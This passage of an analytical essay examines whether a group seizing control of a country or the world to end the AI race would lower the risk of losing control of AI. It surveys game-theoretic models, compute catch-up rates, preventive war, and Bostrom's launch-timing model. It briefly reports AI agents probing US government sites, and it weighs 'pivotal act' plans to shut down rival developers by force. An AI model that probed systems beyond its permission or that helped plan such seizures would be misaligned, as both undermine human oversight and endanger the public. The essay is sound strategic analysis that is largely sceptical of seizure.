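The 75% is also an input to Gan's model, which reproduces it. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. When Gan starts from 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so competition accounts for about 21 percentage points instead of 69. Both versions assume that the danger is over if humans are still in control when the period ends.

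The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are less gloomy about rivalry itself. Their two firms watch each other and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. Three cases follow, depending on how high the hazard of racing is:

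- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement has them keeping pace with safety forever.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and endless racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Racing stops at high hazard because a disaster would end the leader's profits too, so the leader does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. Competition therefore need not lead to disaster if firms can see the danger.

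However, Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, so two firms could keep racing at a level of risk that everyone else would find intolerable. And when safety research is already far behind, the leader races on regardless, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowledge only helps them work out how much safety they need to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can respond when they see a rival cheat. Companies in 2026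 also choose again every few weeks, and they hold unreleased models that rivals cannot see, so the later result seems the better guide.

### Carlsmith's two countries

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, gives a simpler example in an essay on slowing AI development. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival country does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. With these invented figures, the race accounts for 40 to 50 percentage points of risk, which is most of the total.

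Carlsmith argues that the choice of whether to rush, unlike the choice of whether to attack, need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If your rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, since being first lowers the risk of extinction and leaves you in charge. But if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and you may well decide that leading the world isn't worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each would rather have a share of it than a hare, but a hunter who expects his partner to wander off will go after a hare instead.

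Whether the label fits depends on how much you would mind a world led by your rival, which the example leaves open. Let extinction be worth 0, a world that your country leads 1, and a world that your rival leads v. This v is the same thing as 1 − e in Armstrong's model. Suppose also that a world in which neither rushed falls halfway between the two, and that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. With v = 0.5, your expected results are:

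| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your best response is to do what your rival does. If your rival judges its own odds the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both rush, and both countries prefer the first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome would be for both to rush.

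Holding back requires more trust as v falls. At v = 0.5 you should hold back if you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will. At v = 0.2 that chance must be at least 84%. Below v = 1/9 holding back is never the better choice, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith's optimism therefore holds even if the two countries are fairly hostile to each other, but not if they hate each other.

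Carlsmith warns that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush no matter what anyone else does. But if two rushed projects are likely to fail in different ways, so that a second one adds to the danger, holding back may be the only sensible choice even against a rival who rushes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries for which the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning, and in this model self-interest could lead both to a moratorium.

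In the example, the race causes most of the danger, as the first premise of the seizure argument requires. But the race arises from what each side expects of the other, and those expectations can change while both competitors remain in place, so ending the race may not require seizing control.

### What rivals do to behaviour

Models show how competition could affect sensible developers, but there is less evidence of how it actually does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. If companies behave the same way, the number of competitors matters less than how many of them are falling behind.

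The payoffs in that game produce another stag hunt. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe opponent earns 121.6 if no disaster happens, so being unsafe is the better choice unless the risk of disaster is above roughly 51%. A safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4, while two unsafe players earn 68 each if they escape disaster. Against an unsafe opponent, then, being safe is the better choice only if the risk is above about 92%. Between 51% and 92%, a pair of players can settle into both being safe or both being unsafe. Players in an experiment lose only points in a disaster, and people who stood to lose everything might be more careful.

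Outside the laboratory, there are signs that competition weakens safety efforts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first, and that countries may face the same trade-off if they think others are not taking comparable measures. The Trump administration has cited competition as a reason for fewer rules, and Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised safety controls and outside audits but, as Gan notes, accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI.

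None of this separates competition from people's other reasons to hurry. A government may dislike regulation, and a company may want revenue or believe that its products will cure diseases. Those motives would be just as strong without rivals. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 also show that companies in a close race sometimes stop.

Companies that hold back on their own rarely get the others to stop. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three are bound to the same restraint.

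### How much risk extra time would remove

Competition does harm mainly by leaving less time for safety research, so the premise also depends on what researchers would do with more time. The few numerical estimates are judgements. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a rule that required outside assessors to estimate each company's risk, and let the government cap it, would reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a twelve-month pause at the start of the period, with safety research continuing, and uses it to calculate how much a month of research is worth. Gan's 47% for a year's delay therefore follows from the same judgement, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

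The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan went ahead, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with him. He compared that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The plan also includes inspections and openness between the two countries, so the reduction to 15% can't be attributed to the delay alone.

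Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much delay would reduce the risk in total, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He thinks it would be easy to cut the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year for years at least, if perhaps not for decades, and that this would justify the wait. He also thinks AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, which would speed it up. But those systems would need time too, and someone would have to make sure they were safe enough to trust with the work.

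### If alignment is very hard, or easy

People can reject the first premise for opposite reasons. Some think alignment is so difficult that a few extra years would hardly help. Others think it is easy enough for companies to manage while racing.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why both have a point. In that paper's model of two racing players, safety improves with time τ as

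π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is now the rate at which people learn how to make AI safe. Read π as the chance that the AI is safe, and suppose that a race leaves one year for the work while ending the race would leave four. The learning rates below are only illustrations:

| Learning rate per year | Chance of safe AI after 1 year | After 4 years | Gain from ending the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (very hard) | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
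| 0.5 (middling) | 39% | 86% | 47 points |
| 5 (easy) | 99% | almost 100% | under 1 point |

Three more years make a large difference in the middle row and little in the others. The formula is crude, since real research comes in bursts and may depend on having dangerous systems to study, but any curve that starts low and levels off near certainty will give similar results.

Some AI researchers are also near the easy end. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of catastrophe between 5% and 10%. If the total risk is 5%, competition can account for at most five percentage points, and an attempt to seize control would have to be very safe to be worth making. Fudenberg and Koh's result supports the same conclusion, because the firms in their model are most certain to race when racing is least dangerous.

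At the other end, the argument for seizing control sounds most urgent, but a delay of three or four years would help least. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic of the AI Futures Project put the chance of extinction, or at least of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major companies keep making regular progress. Another suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. That critic wanted to delay well over a decade and use the time to make people more intelligent before they tried again.

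These pessimists expect a longer wait for safe AI. At the lowest learning rate in the table, it would take 25 extra years to bring the chance of safe AI to about 40%. Nobody in a race will wait that long, so their view doesn't rule out competition as part of the problem. But a sole controller would have to keep every rival from building dangerous AI for all of that time.

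## Whether a seizure would end the race

The second premise is that a seizure would end competition widely enough and for long enough to lower the risk of losing control of AI. Even after a successful seizure, the race could continue if foreign developers carry on or new ones catch up. The prospect of a seizure could also speed up the race beforehand, because anyone who expects a rival to seize control has a reason to hurry.

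### Rivals at home and abroad

A coup in the United States would leave Chinese laboratories in the race and give them another reason to hurry. In the online discussion of Forethought's coup study, the announcement's author expected much less risk of an AI takeover after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race inside that country. A reader replied that the race between countries still seemed important and would probably stay reckless. The author answered that AI able to carry out a coup must already be very capable, so if the country also had a big lead, its AI would probably soon be strong enough to stop foreign projects too. The author added that a ruler who had seized one country would hardly hesitate to use that AI against them, but conceded that the argument fails if the international race is very tight.

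That is a large concession, because the lead has to leave time for several tasks. Suppose a country is a year ahead, and its new ruler spends four months securing power at home and six months stopping projects abroad. That leaves two months to check the AI that is doing both jobs. If the lead is only six months, foreign developers catch up before the ruler has stopped them.

The ruler also has to be willing to act. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it let the monopoly lapse. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while there was still time. In the essay *Winning arms races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that this plan could in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. Gwern complains that people who want to win the AI race rarely say what they would do after winning it, and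 that asking the AI for ideas won't help if they would refuse to carry out any plan that might work.

This objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner's plan for a democratic alliance than against a seizure, because a usurper has already shown a willingness to use force. But someone willing to overthrow their own government might still be unwilling to disarm a nuclear power.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

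Even if the ruler shut down every large project abroad and then halted development at home to work on safety, small projects might survive in secret. They would have few chips, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power.

Carlsmith works out what this means for a pause. He starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If it halves every h months, a project with a fraction f of the leader's compute draws level with a paused leader after

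t = h × log₂(1/f) months.

A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. One with 1% needs about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years. The 2024 estimate had a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the wait for the 1% project could be from under three years to nearly eight.

Newer estimates are mostly faster. An eight-month halving means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which still relies on a 2024 study, gives a factor of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests and estimates about 6, or about 9 for the most efficient models alone. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the estimate that Carlsmith used, now guesses about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's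 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast followers match what leaders have already done, which is the relevant case here. It found a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, although its forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time to draw level with 10% of the leader's compute | With 1% |
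|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Carlsmith | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20 times | MIRI | 9 months | 18 months |

On the newer figures, a ruler could pause for one and a half to two and a half years, instead of four and a half, if a secret project still had 1% of the leading project's compute.

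Catching up would probably be slower than this after a seizure. Ho calls the evidence for all these estimates shoddy and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the answer by almost a factor of ten. More importantly, much of the measured progress may depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes in how developers design and train models, both of which help more at larger scales. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A secret project that had to stay small would miss part of such gains. Epoch AI estimates that these results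 imply a yearly factor of only 2.2 at the scale of recent large models. At that rate, a project with 1% of the leader's compute would need almost six years to catch up. However, the experiments were all at least 100,000 times smaller than those models, so the estimate relies on a very long extrapolation.

Followers also get some of their savings from distillation, in which they train a cheap model on the outputs of a leader's better one. An early example kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A ruler who withdrew the best models from public use would prevent this, at least for rivals that hadn't already copied or stolen those models.

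Carlsmith also expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it with less compute. But he adds that automated research could make progress faster than it has ever been, and by the time a seizure is possible, AI will presumably be doing much of the research. A surviving project wouldn't need to hire many scientists if it had a copy of a model that could do their work.

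All of this assumes the ruler controls the chips. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a rival that started with 10% of the leader's compute could expand it at that pace while its algorithms improved at Carlsmith's rate, it would catch up in about ten months instead of 27.

The ruler would have to keep rivals behind until the dangerous period was over. In Gan's model, discussed earlier, companies bound by a common rule took 69 months to get through it. At Carlsmith's rate of improvement, rivals would stay behind for that long only if none had more than about 0.25% of the leader's compute. At Ho's rate, the limit would be one part in 560,000, which is a few chips. If safety research needs another 25 years, as a pessimist might think, limiting chips wouldn't keep rivals behind for long enough.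 No rate of improvement would last 25 years, but somebody would catch up even at a much slower one.

When a rival gets close, the ruler has to either find and stop it or restart the race by resuming development before the safety work is finished.

### What a lasting halt would need

Chips are fairly easy to police. Carlsmith points out that the supply chain for advanced chips has very few companies at crucial points, such as ASML and TSMC, and that developers use the chips in large data centres that draw a lot of power. But ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so a ruler who had seized only the United States would need those companies or their governments to cooperate.

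Research on algorithms leaves fewer traces. It needs compute for experiments, which makes it easier to detect, but it doesn't need a factory or a power station. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could suppress it within its own borders, since states already ban some kinds of research and mostly succeed in deterring it. He is much less optimistic about one country checking on another. The United States might be satisfied that China was building no new data centres, but it could hardly be sure that China had no secret, state-backed project using chips it hadn't detected. Carlsmith compares this to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. Despite the treaty, the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years across many facilities.

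To be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research, a ruler would have to know what researchers in every country were working on and how every useful stock of chips was being used. Carlsmith says that such surveillance "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", even if AI did the watching in a way that protected some privacy. He expects a large coalition of willing countries to manage without such surveillance for at least a few years, by controlling chips and tightening the limits as algorithms improve, but he doubts a pause could last for decades.

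A usurper would have two advantages over such a coalition. First, a dictator may not mind running a frightening surveillance system. Second, coalition members have to judge whether each other's systems are safe enough to build, and may have to reveal their best algorithms in the process. Those algorithms could then leak to secret projects and shorten the pause. Carlsmith notes that a country that imposes restraint on its adversaries has less of this problem.

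But both advantages apply only where the ruler has power. Within one country, the ruler would be doing what Carlsmith thinks an ordinary government could do by law. Ending the race in other countries is the hard part, and a usurper would have fewer willing partners there than a coalition would.

### What the intention does to a laboratory and its rivals

A group planning to take control has to prepare, probably for years, while its competitors are still racing. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) is about the effects of that preparation. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with safe and very capable AI should use it to shut down all the others by force. Many more joked about it in a way that made it hard to tell whether they were serious. He asks what it would be like to run a laboratory with that plan.

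Such a laboratory would have to hire people who could accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would keep their distance in response. Distrust would also spread inside the laboratory. As the laboratory grew, colleagues would no longer all know each other, some would leave for competitors, and a new employee who questioned the plan might seem about to betray it. If the team ever had the technology, it would feel pressure to use it at once, before a competitor could stop it or prepare a defence. Critch expects this pressure to make rash decisions hard to prevent.

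Competitors would hear of the plan, if only from former staff. They would then have reason to think that losing the race would mean losing their property and their say over the future, and perhaps to fear for their physical safety. Critch expects this to make them more desperate and more willing to take risks. He argues that a plan to seize control therefore makes the race worse even if no one carries it out.

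Critch thinks humanity should have some means of shutting down an AI that has escaped control, but that AI developers shouldn't hold that power. He also thinks developers could use early evidence of danger to win outside support for regulation, instead of acting alone at the last minute.

This last suggestion got the most resistance in the online discussions. One commenter said that people who favour a pivotal act mostly picture a world in which other institutions aren't worried about AI, and that someone who can't persuade those institutions can't use "humanity should do X" as a plan. Another pointed out that governments had seen alarming demonstrations of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and had not banned it. The same commenter thought that a single group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed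 than an effort by all the major governments, and that this outweighed every problem on Critch's list. Critch answered that the commenter was still judging the act apart from the years of intention that had to come before it.

The commenter and Critch both have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. The commenter compares two ways of stopping dangerous AI. Critch's argument is about how making an attempt compares with making none, which is also the relevant comparison for a seizure. If the attempt has a small chance of success, most of its effect will come from the fear it causes. But this argument is a prediction about how people would behave, and Critch offers no example of a laboratory that held such a plan and suffered from it. He wrote in 2022 that the successful AI companies did not seem to hold this view.

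To avoid this problem, another commenter suggested that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a decent person who happens to end up with AI capable of one should take the opportunity. On this view, decent people wouldn't need to race each other, because each would be content for any of the others to win. This would work if the leading developers trusted each other's motives and competence. But several of them founded their companies because they lacked that trust, so the proposal seems unlikely to calm anyone in the present race.

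Another objection in those discussions was that if a company destroyed the world's AI hardware, every government would regard it as an enemy, rebuild the chip factories, and resume the race with more hostility. To prevent that, the company would have to be able to defeat every army and then govern, or control whoever did. A defender of pivotal acts replied that destroying the hardware without any means of preventing a rebuild wouldn't count as a pivotal act. The defender was right about the definition, but conceded by this reply that a brief, limited use of force would not end the race.

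### One gamble or two

In *Claim*, a short forum post, the pseudonymous yefreitor used a small game to show how a credible plan to stop everyone else could itself drive a race. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate. If neither does, both get 0. If either does, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which gives both −1. If there is no catastrophe, the developer who builds the first safe AI gets u₁ and the other gets a smaller payoff, u₂.

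Suppose first that whoever builds safe AI can immediately stop all other development. The world then takes only one gamble, however many developers are racing. If your rival is going to accelerate, you can't avoid that gamble by staying out, so you may as well join in and have an even chance of winning. Both developers accelerating is therefore a stable outcome at any level of risk, even 99%. Both holding back is stable as well, but only if

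p > u₁/(1 + u₁).

Now suppose that the winner can't stop the loser. If both accelerate, the world takes two gambles, one on each project, and joining a race adds danger. Both accelerating is then stable only if

p < (u₁ − u₂)/(2 + u₁ + u₂).

The condition for both holding back is the same as before. With u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, the two limits are 50% and about 14%, which gives these stable outcomes:

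| Risk per project | Winner can stop the other | Winner can't stop the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both race, total risk 10% | Both race, total risk 19% |
| 30% | Both race, total risk 30% | One races, total risk 30% |
| 60% | Both race (60%) or both hold back (0%) | Both hold back, total risk 0% |

In this game, the power to stop a rival helps when the risk of losing control of AI is low, because both developers would race anyway and one gamble is better than two. When the risk is high, that power does harm. Two developers who would otherwise have held back can get stuck in a race both would prefer to avoid, because each fears that the other will race and then take over. The expectation of a seizure does the most damage when AI is very dangerous, which is also when the argument for seizing control is strongest.

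When the winner can stop the loser and p is above the limit, mutual restraint survives a small chance that the other player slips up, because each player does strictly worse by accelerating while the other holds back. Yefreitor, who admits to not having checked the results carefully, wrongly claims that restraint never survives such a chance when the winner can stop the loser. At a risk of 60% in the example, a player should hold back if they think there is at least a one in three chance that their rival will too. So a credible plan for a seizure makes restraint harder to reach but still possible.

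The result also depends on how much the two sides dislike each other. If each side values the other's victory at −0.5 instead of 0.5, it remains stable for both to race up to a risk of 60%, even when the winner can't carry out a pivotal act to stop the loser.

### When the winner takes everything

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 paper on whether two states would agree to a moratorium, separately measures how much is at stake in winning. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser shares fully in the benefits at W = 0 and gets nothing at W = 1. If control of AI is lost, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a state that pauses to put safety first has no such risk but is less likely to win.

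For two equally matched states with fairly little uncertainty about the contest, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| Winner's advantage W | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A mutual race is stable until C reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |

When the winner takes everything, a pause will hold only if both states regard a loss of control as at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. At W = 0.4, almost any fear of losing control is enough for a pause to hold. A larger prize also makes a race harder to leave. In the top row, a state whose rival is racing should race too, unless it considers a loss of control nearly nine times as bad as victory is good.

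A state that is behind has less to lose by breaking a mutual pause, so C must be higher to keep it in one. Suppose W is 1 and one state has a 73% chance of winning if both act alike. That state will keep to the pause if C is above 0.4, but the other will do so only if C is above 2.8.

A credible threat of seizure pushes W towards 1, since the losers can expect to be ruled by the winner. Someone planning a seizure might try to bring W down by promising to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, as Aschenbrenner suggested the United States should. But the promise would come from someone who intended to overthrow their own government, and foreign governments would have no court or parliament to hold that person to it.

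Like yefreitor's first game, the model treats the race as over once somebody wins. The paper lists this as a limitation, because a losing state might go on to build its own AI, which would change both the risk and the incentives. The model therefore assumes what has to be shown to establish the second premise.

### Preventive war and sabotage

States that fear subjugation can attack a rival's AI project as well as speed up their own. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what follows from the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. These are that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If both are true, China and Russia have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their existence. They might expect it to make their nuclear weapons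 useless for deterrence. They would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished, since afterwards it would be too late. An adversary might judge that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, and that this was a smaller risk than permanent defeat.

Secrecy doesn't get the project out of this. If spies can steal its results, rivals keep up with it and there is no decisive lead. If they can't, its rivals have only force left. Very tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman find three circumstances in which a state could approach superintelligence without a serious risk of war:

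- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they aren't racing, and there is little reason to race against them.
- It successfully hides its progress, which would be difficult given the energy, chips and researchers involved.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning themselves. The race is then very close, and nobody has any time to spare for safety.

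Almost the same argument applies to a seizure. Anyone who says that a small group could use AI to stop every other developer is assuming that AI would give the group a decisive advantage, and foreign governments can make the same assumption. The group needs a long lead to have time for safety, but a long lead frightens its rivals, who may leave it alone if the lead is short.

Unlike an openly declared national project, a coup may look to other countries like an ordinary company or government building AI until it happens, so they might not respond to it as a bid for world power until the new ruler was in place. That could help someone seize one country, but it wouldn't help much when the ruler then moved against projects abroad, because everyone could see what was happening.

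Katzke and Futerman describe what rational governments would have reason to do, and real governments may act differently. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players in a war game risk nothing. In the 1940s, the United States had about four years to attack the Soviet nuclear programme and did not. Governments might hesitate over AI too, particularly if they weren't sure how close a rival was.

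In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect that if a state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would stop short of war and sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it knows that the others would disable any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

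Critics doubt that this would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states can't easily tell how far a rival has got. Everyone could see a nuclear test, but a laboratory can keep its best model secret, and a state that misjudged its rival's progress would act too late or attack a project that posed no threat. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the proposal has no stable equilibrium and that the uncertainty invites miscalculation. Carlsmith also thinks such a regime looks dangerously unstable, since it relies on countries failing to develop good defences against sabotage. But he sees a serious advantage in the fact that it could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone having to organise it.

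In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered some of these critics. They argue that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case. They see the task as adding measures to make the standoff more stable.

Most of these writers agree that rivals would try to interfere, which matters more to the seizure argument than whether deterrence would keep the peace. If sabotage works, no group gains sole control of the world, though a coup inside one country might still succeed. If sabotage fails because projects are too well hidden or defended, the group planning a seizure has a chance, but so do its rivals, and none of them can tell who is ahead. Each then has a reason to move early, with whatever AI it has at the time.

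## Whether a ruler without rivals would slow down

Even if a seizure works and nobody will catch up with the new ruler for many years, the ruler may still have reasons to hurry AI development. The ruler may want what advanced AI can provide, fear losing power before it arrives, or not believe in the danger at all. Any of these could make the third premise, that the ruler will slow development down, false.

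A leader who feels far ahead doesn't always want to use the lead for safety work. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Aschenbrenner had hoped that a large lead would give America room for safety work, but Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, treated the lead as something to protect. China is still a competitor, so this is weak evidence about how a ruler without rivals would act.

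### What delay costs people who are alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long it would be worth waiting if only the interests of people alive today counted. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where a patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die in the meantime.

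In his basic model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. But people can also wait while safety research reduces that risk. Let

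- m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%);
- m₁ be the yearly risk of death after a successful launch (1/1,400);
- p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today;
- r be the rate at which safety research reduces that risk.

A launch after t years then gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p·e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

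Waiting a little longer makes sense if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have gone well. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk p, which affects only how long the risk takes to fall that far. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (r of about 0.105), the threshold is 19%. People who start at a risk of 50% should then wait 9.4 years, and those who start at 80% should wait 13.8 years, but those who start at 5% should launch immediately.

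Most of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are fairly short. When research goes quickly, the risk soon becomes acceptable, so the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk starts at 50% and halves each year. When research goes very slowly, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If the same starting risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. The best wait reaches several decades only when the starting risk is extreme and progress is slow but not hopeless. For example, it is 35.5 years when the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year.

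Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In that version, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. A ruler who followed this advice would slow down only near the end.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, took *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the paper's online discussion that he would not endorse, all things considered, a view that counts only existing people. Whether or not that view is right, a prediction about a ruler depends on whether the ruler would care more about staying alive than about future generations, and many people would.

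### An ageing ruler

Bostrom says that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He doesn't apply this to dictators, so what follows is an inference from his model. A ruler with ten years left to live has a yearly risk of death of about 10%. If safety research still removes 10% of the risk from AI each year, this ruler does best to launch once that risk falls to 48%. Starting from a 50% risk of killing everyone, including the ruler, that means waiting about four months.

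Humanity as a whole can wait much longer than an individual can. Carlsmith makes the same comparison for civilisation, which risks a catastrophe from another source while it waits, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, as an individual risks dying. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. For individuals he uses 0.75% a year, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already used the same kind of reasoning to derive a threshold for humanity, which is equivalent to Bostrom's formula with m₁ set to zero.

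Applying these formulas to a starting risk of 50%, with research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, gives very different answers:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler with 10 years to live | 10% | 48% | 4 months |
| A ruler with 20 years to live | 5% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| The average person, on Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
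| The average person, on Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 6% | 20 years |
| Humanity, on Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 1% | 38 years |

The 38-year figure is only illustrative, since research is unlikely to remove a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades. Carlsmith concludes only that a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer, is likely to be worth it for a civilisation that gives future generations a lot of weight. He also warns that the background risk could rise during the wait, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Still, the oldest ruler in the table would accept about fifty times the level of risk that would be best for humanity.

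Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is significantly too high. That rate and a lower one of 0.75% seem to suit different lengths of delay. The lower rate is about right for the next few years because most people alive today are fairly young, but if it stayed constant, they would live another 133 years on average. Bostrom's rate gives a realistic life expectancy but overstates how many people would die early in a delay, so a pause of a few years would do less harm than his model suggests.

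The ageing ruler would also undo some of the benefit of better safety methods. If a discovery cut the starting risk from 80% to 60%, this ruler would launch after about two years instead of nearly five, and the risk at launch would be 48% either way. Binder warned of a similar "risk compensation effect", in which spreading a safety technique leads selfish actors to launch when the risk is still too high for everyone else.

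A ruler may not think like this, however. Carlsmith points out that if Bostrom's models described self-interest correctly, people should be obsessed with living long enough to benefit from safe superintelligence, and most people clearly aren't. Rulers have pleasant lives to lose, and Bostrom expects people who are comfortable and secure to prefer a later launch. If the ruler with ten years to live cared 3% less about each successive year, the best wait would grow from four months to about nineteen months. A healthy ruler of forty would be close to Bostrom's average person.

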